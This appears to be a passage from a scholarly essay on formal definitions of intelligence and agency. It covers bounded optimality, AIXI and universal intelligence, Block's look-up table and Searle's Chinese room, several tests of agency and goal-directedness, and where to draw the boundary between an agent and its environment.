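Their example of a strictly bounded-optimal agent is a machine that reads postal codes and sorts letters into bins. Its program is a sequence of rules, each with a run time and a quality, which is the chance of choosing the right bin. The machine has to act by the time the next letter arrives, so it follows the highest-quality rule that has finished by then.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with three rules. A quick rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium rule has 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a slow rule has 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0 to 10 seconds.

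If the machine runs all three rules in order, the quick rule finishes after 2 seconds and the medium rule after 7. The slow rule would finish after 14, which is always too late. The next letter has a 50% chance of arriving between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance of arriving after 7, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium rule alone has a 50% chance of finishing in time and also scores 0.25. The slow rule alone has a 30% chance of finishing in time and scores 0.21.

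The same arithmetic gives the scores on a machine that runs at half the speed and on one that runs at twice the speed.

| Program | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule alone | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium rule alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule alone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Medium, then slow | 0 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Quick, medium, then slow | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

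The best single rule is different on each machine. Running the medium rule and then the slow one ties for the best score at both the original and double speeds, but it scores nothing at half speed, where only the quick rule can finish in time. No program built from these rules is best on all three machines, so a designer cannot know which to choose without considering the hardware.

Russell and Subramanian prove that if the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. A sequence of rules helps when the deadline is uncertain, because the machine can use an earlier rule's answer if time runs out.

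They also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose quickly with run time, from 59% at one second to 93% at three. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as letters arrived less regularly. The gain is modest and the task artificial, but they cite an existing sorter that used a single network.

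### AIXI as a perfectly rational agent

Russell and Subramanian's average becomes Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(f, μ), the universal intelligence Υ of the policy f, if E contains all the computable environments that Legg and Hutter allow, 2^(−K(μ)) replaces p(μ), and the utility of a history is the total reward the agent receives in it. AIXI is the policy with the highest average, so it is perfectly rational in Russell's sense for this choice of environments, probabilities and utility.

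Two of the remaining differences are minor. First, Russell and Subramanian's probabilities must add up to 1, while Legg and Hutter's weights may add up to less. Dividing each weight by the total would fix this without changing the ranking of agents, because it would divide every agent's score by the same number. Second, Russell and Subramanian's environments are deterministic, while Legg and Hutter's can be random. Russell and Subramanian say that they could extend their definitions to random environments and that none of their results depends significantly on the difference.

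Legg and Hutter make a larger change by using reward in place of a utility function over states. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent may never find out how well it is doing. A mail sorter can be excellent without learning whether a letter reached the right address. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment would send the sorter a reward, which it could use to improve. Υ therefore measures success at tasks in which the agent receives its score as it goes along, but in many real tasks the agent receives no such score. Russell later criticised giving machines a fixed objective, whether as a reward or as a utility function.

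The two approaches also differ in who chooses the environments. Russell and Subramanian leave the choice to the designer, so the best agent for sorting mail need not be good at chess. Legg and Hutter fix the same environments and weights for all agents, because they want to measure intelligence in general.

AIXI does not meet any of Russell's other standards. It is not even calculatively rational, since no program can work out all its actions, however long it runs. In his 2000 paper on AIXI, Hutter described a computable version called AIXItl and argued that it is more intelligent than any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps for each action. But AIXItl itself takes about t × 2^l steps for each action, so it would run out of time on a machine that allowed every agent only t steps. If the other agents' programs can be 100 bits long, AIXItl needs about 10^30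 times as much time as they do.

One could also combine the two definitions by asking which program on a given machine has the highest Υ. This would be bounded optimality with Legg and Hutter's environments and weights. The environments would have to run on a clock and treat "no answer yet" as an action, as Russell and Subramanian's do. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one would again be best, though nobody could calculate its exact score.

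### Whether limits belong in the definition

Russell and Subramanian built on earlier work by Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon argued in 1955 that economists should replace their perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. He mostly studied satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. Russell and Subramanian found this useful for describing how limited agents decide, but thought it offered no general account of how to design a good one.

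Several definitions of intelligence include such limits. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that intelligent action occurs "within some limits of speed and complexity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". The computer scientist David Poole and his co-authors wrote that an intelligent agent makes appropriate choices given "perceptual limitations and finite computation". The limits are most prominent in Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

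Legg and Hutter call these additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, the definition need not say so. If the limits are not fundamental, someone might discover a vastly more powerful form of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They agree that AI researchers should try to get as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computing, but they treat this as a goal for engineers.

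Limits on computing resources are superfluous only if slowness already lowers an agent's score. Slowness lowers the mail sorter's score because a late answer is worth nothing, but it has no effect in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the environment stays paused until the agent acts. Removing the limits from their definition therefore changes the result, and the highest score goes to an agent that nobody can build. Legg and Hutter could make a separate clause about resources unnecessary by adding a clock to their environments.

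The rat example is a good argument against dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses. It counts most against Kurzweil's definition, because a rat with human abilities would presumably use its brain better than a human does. Yet Legg and Hutter thought Kurzweil's definition was one of those that might be merely superfluous.

Using bounded optimality to rank agents would also give the wrong answer. In the mail-sorter example, the medium rule alone is a bounded-optimal program at the original speed, where it scores 0.25. On the faster machine it scores 0.375 but is no longer the best program available. Few people would call the slower sorter more intelligent because it is closer to the limit of its hardware. But Russell and Subramanian offered bounded optimality as a goal for designers, and their value V would give the rat and the human equal scores for equal results. The rat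 example is therefore not an objection to using bounded optimality as they intended.

Wang's position is harder to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's. He uses "insufficient knowledge and resources" to mean that a system has a fixed capacity, faces new problems that can arrive at any moment and need answers in time, and cannot rule out surprises. Legg and Hutter accept part of this, because an agent in their framework does not know which environment it is in. Agents that learn quickly from little experience also score higher on Υ. AIXI has insufficient knowledge but unlimited resources, so Wang's definition excludes it.

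Wang accepts this consequence. In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he writes that every theory leaves something out, but that a theory loses much of its relevance if it leaves out a defining feature of its subject. He regards limited resources as a defining feature of intelligence. In his view, limited and unlimited systems "have fundamentally different properties", and a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow.

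The three mail-sorting rules do not support this. As the machine gets faster, the score from using only the slow rule approaches 0.7, the best an infinitely fast machine could achieve with these rules. A result in game theory supports Wang better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds, two players with unlimited computing power will betray each other every time. They reason that betrayal is best in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states can settle into a stable pattern of almost complete cooperation, as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

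Limits can therefore change which behaviour makes sense, as well as how closely an agent approaches an ideal. Designers have good reason to account for them from the start, but this doesn't show that a machine without limits would lack intelligence. On this point, Legg and Hutter are closer to how people use the word. A system could also adapt constantly under severe limits and still achieve very little. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin think his definition captures much of what matters but should give somewhat more weight to success at tasks, as we do when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

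Psychologists have made more use of resource limits than AI researchers who want to measure intelligence. In the 1970s and 1980s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways people depart from perfect rationality. Russell observes that many researchers now reinterpret such mistakes as signs of a program that suits the limits of the human brain. In 2014 Edward Vul and his colleagues argued that people may be right to base many decisions on one or a few mental samples of what might happen. Suppose one sample leads to the right choice 70% of the time, and following the majority of three samples does so 78% of the time. If taking a sample and acting on the decision each take a second, a person makes about 35 right choices in 100 seconds using one sample per decision, and about 20 using three. If each action took a minute, the extra samples would be worth the time.

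In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described a general method of this kind, which they called resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies a task and the limits on the mind, works out the best strategy within those limits, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process. The idea is fruitful in Carnap's sense because it generates predictions that experiments can check. But a researcher who can choose the limits after seeing the behaviour could make almost any mistake look optimal. Russell himself says that the reinterpretation works "if you make enough assumptions". The method is most convincing when there is separate evidence for the limits.

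### The look-up table and the Chinese room

Computing limits also affect the objection about a table of stored answers, which the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. His table covers every possible conversation, and he thought it obvious that a machine that looks up its replies there has no intelligence of its own. The table would be enormous, since there are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, and only roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence requires only that such a machine be logically possible.

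Legg and Hutter accept such a look-up table as intelligent if its Υ is high, writing that "we simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Their theory requires this, because Leike and Hutter's computable agent with a nearly perfect score is itself a finite table, and so a look-up table is among the most intelligent computable agents by this measure.

Bounded optimality rules out Block's machine in practice, because the table would not fit in any real computer. But it allows the machine in principle, because Russell and Subramanian also begin with what an agent does, not "whether it thinks at all", and a table could be the best program on a large enough computer. Wang's definition excludes it, because a system that already has an answer to everything lacks neither knowledge nor resources. Legg and Hutter mention two other ways to exclude it. David Dowe proposed that the Turing test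 also require the machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, and Ricardo Gudwin wanted to examine how a system works as well as how it performs.

The table may seem unintelligent partly because we assume that somebody else must have worked out the answers. A student who recites a memorised proof gets little credit because we expect the student to fail when the question changes. Block's table also contains the answers to all the changed questions, so the usual practical reason for caring whether an answer was memorised does not apply. Anyone who still denies that the table is intelligent must hold that intelligence depends on how an agent arrives at its actions, and no definition based only on behaviour can satisfy them. Many people do use the word "intelligent" this way, which counts somewhat against Υ by Carnap's standard of similarity.

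In 1980, John Searle made a similar objection about understanding, known as the Chinese room. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book, answering written questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. By matching the symbols to the rules, he could produce replies that looked to people outside like a native speaker's. He concluded that a computer could follow a program perfectly without understanding anything.

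Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If the room performs exactly as well as someone who understands Chinese, they see no practical importance in the difference and are not sure how to define it. If understanding does improve performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already includes that situation and so partly measures understanding. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, and they expect creativity to help an agent adapt.

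This reply defends the definition without refuting Searle. He could accept that the room has a high Υ and still say that nobody in it understands Chinese, because his claim was about understanding, not performance. Time limits would not do much to refute him either, since his argument does not depend on speed. A man leafing through an immense rule book might take years over each reply, and people outside would notice the delay, but Searle could suppose that the man works faster.

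## What counts as an agent

Legg and Hutter would call a look-up table intelligent if it performed well enough. This requires counting the table as an agent, which many writers on agency would not do. A thermostat is a simpler case of the same disagreement. It measures a room's temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It perceives, acts and reliably achieves something, with little more than a switch. Depending on the definition, it is an agent, a borderline case or not an agent.

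### Informal definitions, criterion by criterion

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving and acting. A thermostat qualifies, and so does a calculator's square-root function, whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. They even treat a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and does the right thing by moving its hands. Their definition can be this broad because they meant it as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents".

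Many writers also require autonomy, but they disagree about what it is. *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) defines an autonomous system as one that operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. A thermostat fits this definition to some extent. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, so a thermostat is not autonomous in their sense because it learns nothing from experience. They imagine a clock whose owner takes it from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in a mechanism to reset the hands on the right day, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer.

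Autonomy is one of four properties in what Wooldridge and Jennings call the weak notion of agency. The others are social ability (communicating with other agents or people), reactivity (responding in good time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal). A thermostat reacts but never takes the initiative. Researchers who use the strong notion also describe or build agents using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief, desire, intention and obligation.

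In 1996 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser added a requirement about time. They defined an autonomous agent as one that has "its own agenda" and keeps pursuing it by sensing and changing its surroundings, so that its actions affect what it senses later (quoted in Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*). This excludes the calculator, because the number on its display has no regular effect on the next keystrokes. The thermostat senses the air its heater has warmed, but somebody else chose the temperature, so it is doubtful whether the agenda is its own.

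Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues were stricter about goals. In their 2009 account, an agent sets itself apart from its surroundings and regulates its interactions with them by norms that come from what it needs to keep existing. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which uses this account to compare language models with living things, gives a bacterium as an example of an agent. A thermostat does not qualify, because its survival does not depend on whether the room is warm.

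In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent without reference to goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) summarises their conditions as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which means learning from past interactions. A thermostat does not qualify because it does not learn. A program that met all three conditions would count as an agent even if it pursued no goal.

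### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how an observer predicts what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up, while one who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. But one can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. In 1990 Yoav Shoham described a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

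Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. Under this definition, whether something is an agent depends partly on what the observer knows. John McCarthy wrote in 1978 that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful when we do not fully know the structure. A tenant might find it handy to predict a thermostat by ascribing beliefs to it, but an engineer with a wiring diagram does not need to. More knowledge does not always remove the need, though. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that even a complete technical description of a computer is hardly a practical way to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon.

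### What the bare policy gains and loses

Legg and Hutter drop nearly all of these criteria. Their agent is a policy π, and they write that it "could be anything". One of their examples is an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, the square root of the constant e = 2.718... This program ignores everything it observes and has no goal.

It can still have a score. Suppose it plays the Two Coins Game, and its guess at the number of heads is the remainder when each digit is divided by three. If all ten digits turn up equally often, it guesses "no heads" 40% of the time and each of the other answers 30% of the time. With fair coins, it wins 32.5% of the rounds, while a player who always guesses "one head" wins 50%. With coins that land heads nine times in ten, it wins about 30%, and the player who always guesses "one head" wins 18%.

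This generality is the main advantage of the formal notion, because it lets us compare a rat, a company and an unfamiliar machine without first settling whether each deserves a test. But it also means that the word "agent" no longer distinguishes agents from anything else. A rock is a policy that always does nothing, and like every other policy it has a universal intelligence above zero. Legg and Hutter write that their definition applies to systems that receive and generate information "with view to achieving goals", but the formula does not require a system to have a goal. They did consider an agent with no objective to which it could apply its intelligence, but set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

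### Agents and devices

Legg later helped to restore the distinction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's two stances into a calculation that compares two hypotheses about a system's behaviour. Under the device hypothesis, the system follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. Under the agent hypothesis, it is trying, more or less competently, to maximise some utility function. The device hypothesis averages over many possible rules and the agent hypothesis over many possible goals, so each gives the observed behaviour a probability. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

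P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.1 if the system is an agent and 0.01 if it is a device. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would now assign a probability of 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, to the system being an agent. If the observer had initially thought a device ten times as likely, that probability would be 0.5.

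Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chose each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 4^24 different rules, or about 280 trillion. Under the agent hypothesis, it headed for one of the balloons, with some proportion of wrong steps. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classed as an agent, by almost 100,000 to 1, so an agent need not be very competent. Random movement fitted both hypotheses badly, but the method has no third option, and it gave the device hypothesis a probability of 92%.

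The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. A device explained this path much better than an agent with a single fixed goal did, but an agent that could change goals along the way explained it better than the device.

Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as "on the knife edge" between device and agent. The rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description is much better than the other. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to classify as an agent, even though it can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is very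 short to state.

In the most general version of the method, which Orseau and colleagues considered, the device hypothesis includes every computable rule, weighted by the length of its program, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. One such program is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, the device hypothesis can imitate any agent by adding about c bits to the description of its goal. The odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed roughly 2^c to 1, however long one watches. Penalising slow programs gives this imitation less weight, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a handicap for the agent hypothesis, but somebody has to choose its size, and the choice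 can decide close cases.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happened to be the right size to block a pipe would behave optimally for stopping the water, but only by accident, because it would do nothing different in a wider pipe. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

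Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice should choose left. An experimenter can change the ice or the usual position of the cheese, give the mouse enough trials to notice, and see whether its rule for choosing changes. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments reveal which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

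The thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, when a program has learned from reward and can no longer change, they count its training process as an agent but generally not the finished program. They consider this an important insight because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

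The test depends on what counts as changing a policy. The mouse changes the rule it follows from one trial to the next. But a policy in Legg and Hutter's sense covers whole histories, so one policy can include "go right, and switch to left if that stops working". AIXI learns constantly without changing its policy in this sense. One must therefore define a single trial before asking whether the system adapts between trials. The algorithm also counts a person and a robot as one agent if they share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is an error.

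### Degrees of goal-directedness

Some of the same researchers later replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little else as possible. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For a single choice among n options, the score is

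MEG = average of [log p(choice) − log(1/n)]

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness and p(choice) is the probability that the prediction gave to the choice the system made. If there are several choices, their contributions add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because failing that consistently is unlikely to be an accident.

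By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 0.69 at every reading. It is as goal-directed as anything could be in so small a task, although Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent. A system that makes more choices can provide more evidence that it is pursuing a goal. Success at an easier goal is weaker evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target region in a grid with four rows and ten columns, the best policy's score for reaching it fell because more policies could succeed.

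The score depends heavily on which goals one considers. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum if the goals considered include doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. It makes more sense to measure goals that concern the text's effects. But a system may pursue something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score shows only a lack of evidence of goal-directedness.

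### Whether agency depends on the observer

These methods all leave something for the observer to choose, such as the possible goals, the variables or the length of a trial. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They adapt Barandiaran's account into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. Deciding whether a system meets these conditions requires a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as meeting them.

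Goals are the clearest example of a criterion for agency that needs further definition. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so a further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Adaptation also needs further definition. A working thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting them stays the same. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

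Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work. They make a good case that agency depends on the choice of frame, but a weaker one that this choice is arbitrary. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists agree about it once they fix the frame. Some frames may also be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between them by how well they help to predict or explain a system, which would be a return to Dennett's approach.

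*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues the opposite, that a true agent must draw its own boundary and determine its own goals. If a system needs an outside agent to mark it off from its surroundings, that agent needs another to mark it off, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to an observer-based theory of how agents come to exist, but it matters less to someone who already has two machines and wants to know which performs better.

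### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to a thermostat, a chess program such as Deep Blue, a language model answering one question, and the same model working for a day with tools such as a web browser. Few of the writers discuss all four cases, so most of the answers are inferred from their definitions.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Model answering one question | Same model with tools for a day |
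|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be viewed as perceiving and acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak notion of agency | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Pursues its own agenda over time | Only if a goal set by others counts | Only if a goal set by others counts | No | Only if a goal set by others counts |
| Sustains itself by its own norms | No | No | No | No |
| Easiest to predict from beliefs and desires | Borderline | Yes | Usually | Yes |
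| Has a policy π | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More probably an agent than a device | About even | Yes | Little evidence | Probably |
| Would adapt if its actions had other effects | Only with its designers | Only with its programmers | If someone tells it | If it notices |
| Goal-directedness | Maximum for its task | High for winning | Depends on the effects measured | High if it reliably gets results |

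Deep Blue may not count as an agent under the weak notion because it communicates only through its moves. It fails the adaptation test because, if bishops began to move like knights, it would keep planning with the old rules until its programmers intervened. A program that read the rules from a file before each game might pass this test.

The answers for the language model differ mainly because a day's work provides more evidence than one reply. Suppose each step it takes is 10% more probable if it is an agent than if it is a device. Starting from even odds, one step raises the probability that it is an agent to 52%. A hundred steps raise the odds to nearly 14,000 to 1 in favor of an agent.

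A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, but it can still adapt by responding to what it reads. If a user explains that the audience will do the opposite of whatever the model recommends, the model can change its recommendation. Miehling and colleagues, who build on Kenton and colleagues' definition, call this contextual adaptation. They require an agent to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in degrees. They exclude the thermostat and count a language model with tools as an agent.

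Even a language model answering a single question is arguably an agent. It generates its answer piece by piece, using the text so far to produce each new piece. If that text counts as part of its environment, the model acts over time and affects its own later inputs.

### Repairing the word

The model in the last two columns is the same, so these tests classify the whole arrangement around it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found people using "agent" for everything from a single prompt and response to systems that carry out many steps. They propose five levels, depending on how much of the surrounding program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the next three levels, the model first chooses between branches of the program, then chooses which tools to use, then decides whether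 to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. A model is at the lowest level when it answers one question, and would be at one of the top two when it works with tools for a day.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two papers from one AI conference that use "agents" differently, one for language models that together make medical decisions and the other for programs that learn games such as hide and seek from reward. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, the pursuit of goals through planning over several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots fail these requirements, and systems that pass are then rated on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and coherence over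 time. Orseau and colleagues describe AlphaGo's policy network as strongly inviting the intentional stance, but it would fail Bent's requirements because it reacts without planning.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They use these to profile AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. Unlike a single label, a profile can show that a system is powerful in one domain and useless elsewhere. Wissuchek and Zschech combine the conditions of Floridi and Sanders with Barandiaran's into eight dimensions.

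Scales of agency can help a buyer or regulator describe what a system does, but they do not settle what an agent is, since they differ in how many dimensions they use and whether they set a minimum. They would also make a poor entry requirement for a definition of intelligence. Efficacy, generality and the ability to learn are much of what universal intelligence already measures, so a system that lacked them would be penalized twice.

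### Whether intelligence needs a test of agency

Legg and Hutter don't need to require that a system be an agent before scoring it, because their measure covers a wide range of environments. Suppose the left button gives all the reward in one environment and the right button gives it in another. Swapping the buttons takes only a short addition to the environment's program, so the two environments have similar weights. A device that always presses left gets all the reward in the first and none in the second. To do well in both, a system has to find out which button is rewarded and press it, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The same is true of countless other pairs, so no rock or digit-printing program can reach a high score by accident. It makes little difference whether we call systems with very low scores poor agents or not agents at all.

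A test of agency is more useful for interpreting a low score. If cheese is the reward, a mouse that always runs away from it does worse than one that wanders at random, yet MacDermott and colleagues would give the fleeing mouse the highest possible score for goal-directedness. It may be capable but want something else. Within that environment, universal intelligence cannot distinguish this mouse from an incompetent one, because it measures success only at the goal the environment sets. This matters little for a machine built to maximise reward, but it matters for people and animals because they bring their own goals to a test.

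Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system must behave like an agent to score highly, but a chess program can pursue its goal very effectively and still score close to zero. Agency and intelligence are therefore better treated as separate questions. The definition still needs someone to specify which inputs and outputs belong to the system, because otherwise there is no policy to score.

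## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Legg and Hutter treat the agent and the environment as separate systems that interact only by exchanging symbols, with the agent sending actions and receiving percepts. The environment cannot read the agent's memory, rewrite its program or switch it off. The policy π already specifies a response to every possible history, so no event in the environment can change it.

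An environment can still approximate an agent's death by ignoring every action after a certain point and sending no more reward. The formula would represent a robot that drives off a cliff this way. But it cannot describe a power surge that damages a program's memory and changes how the program itself chooses. The nearest substitute is an environment that replaces the agent's choices with others. Separating the agent from the environment also excludes the side effects of thinking, so the electricity a real computer uses and the heat it gives off as it calculates cannot affect an agent's score.

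### The body

In a robot, the boundary between agent and environment normally falls between the control program and the machinery. The program sends the instruction "lift", and the motors and the weight of the box determine what happens next. Suppose two warehouse robots run the same program, but one robot's arm can lift 50 kilograms and the other's can lift 5. If every box weighs 20 kilograms, only the first robot can move them. The two programs have the same universal intelligence because they have the same policy. The arms belong to two different environments, and each program's score includes its performance in both.

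The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers it naive to conclude from the informal sentence that the stronger robot is more intelligent because it achieves more of its goals. He reworded the definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and told a reader who questioned the change that "cognitive" rules out counting strength. He thought "tasks" was accurate because each of Legg and Hutter's environments already includes a goal, in the form of its rewards. Ngo's version is easier to understand than the formula, but using it requires deciding which tasks are cognitive. The formula avoids that decision, though applying it still requires choosing where the symbols begin.

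The boundary between agent and environment is harder to draw for living things than for robots. Legg and Hutter mention a human pressing keys as one possible agent. If the boundary is at the keyboard, the fingers are part of the agent, and a person whose hands shake would lose reward by mistyping. Drawing the boundary at the nerves would put the fingers in the environment, but nobody knows how to connect a person's nerves to an arbitrary computable environment. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a rat's score would also depend on whether the experimenter presented the observations as smells or as lights.

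### A language model and its tools

A language model often runs inside a larger program that stores notes, calls tools and controls when the model generates more text. One could count either the model alone or the whole program as the agent. Suppose the only tool is a calculator and there are only two environments, with made-up weights. One sets long multiplication problems and has a weight of 1/4. The other sets the same problems but also provides a calculator, which makes the environment's program longer, so it has a weight of 1/16.

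| What counts as the agent | Value without a calculator in the environment | Value with one | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.131 |
| The model and its own calculator | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.281 |

Counting the calculator as part of the agent rather than the environment more than doubles the score, although the model and calculator still work together in the same way and earn the same reward in any one episode. The score changes because universal intelligence also depends on how the agent would do in every other environment. Most environments do not contain a calculator, so an agent that includes one does better in them.

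Notes and repeated attempts can also improve a model's performance. A model that sees only the latest observation cannot learn to alternate between up and down, but the same model with a notes file can. The surrounding program can make a fairly reliable model more accurate by running it three times on each question and taking the majority answer, if its errors are independent.

McCarthy's phrase "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals" distinguishes a brain from an arm, but it doesn't settle whether a calculator is part of the agent, because a calculator is equipment that computes. The best boundary between agent and environment depends on why someone wants the score. A company buying a finished product needs to know how the whole system performs, while a laboratory comparing two models should draw the boundary around each model and keep everything else the same. A score means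 little without a description of what was inside the boundary, because one could raise almost any system's score by including the internet and the people who answer questions on it.

### An agent inside its world

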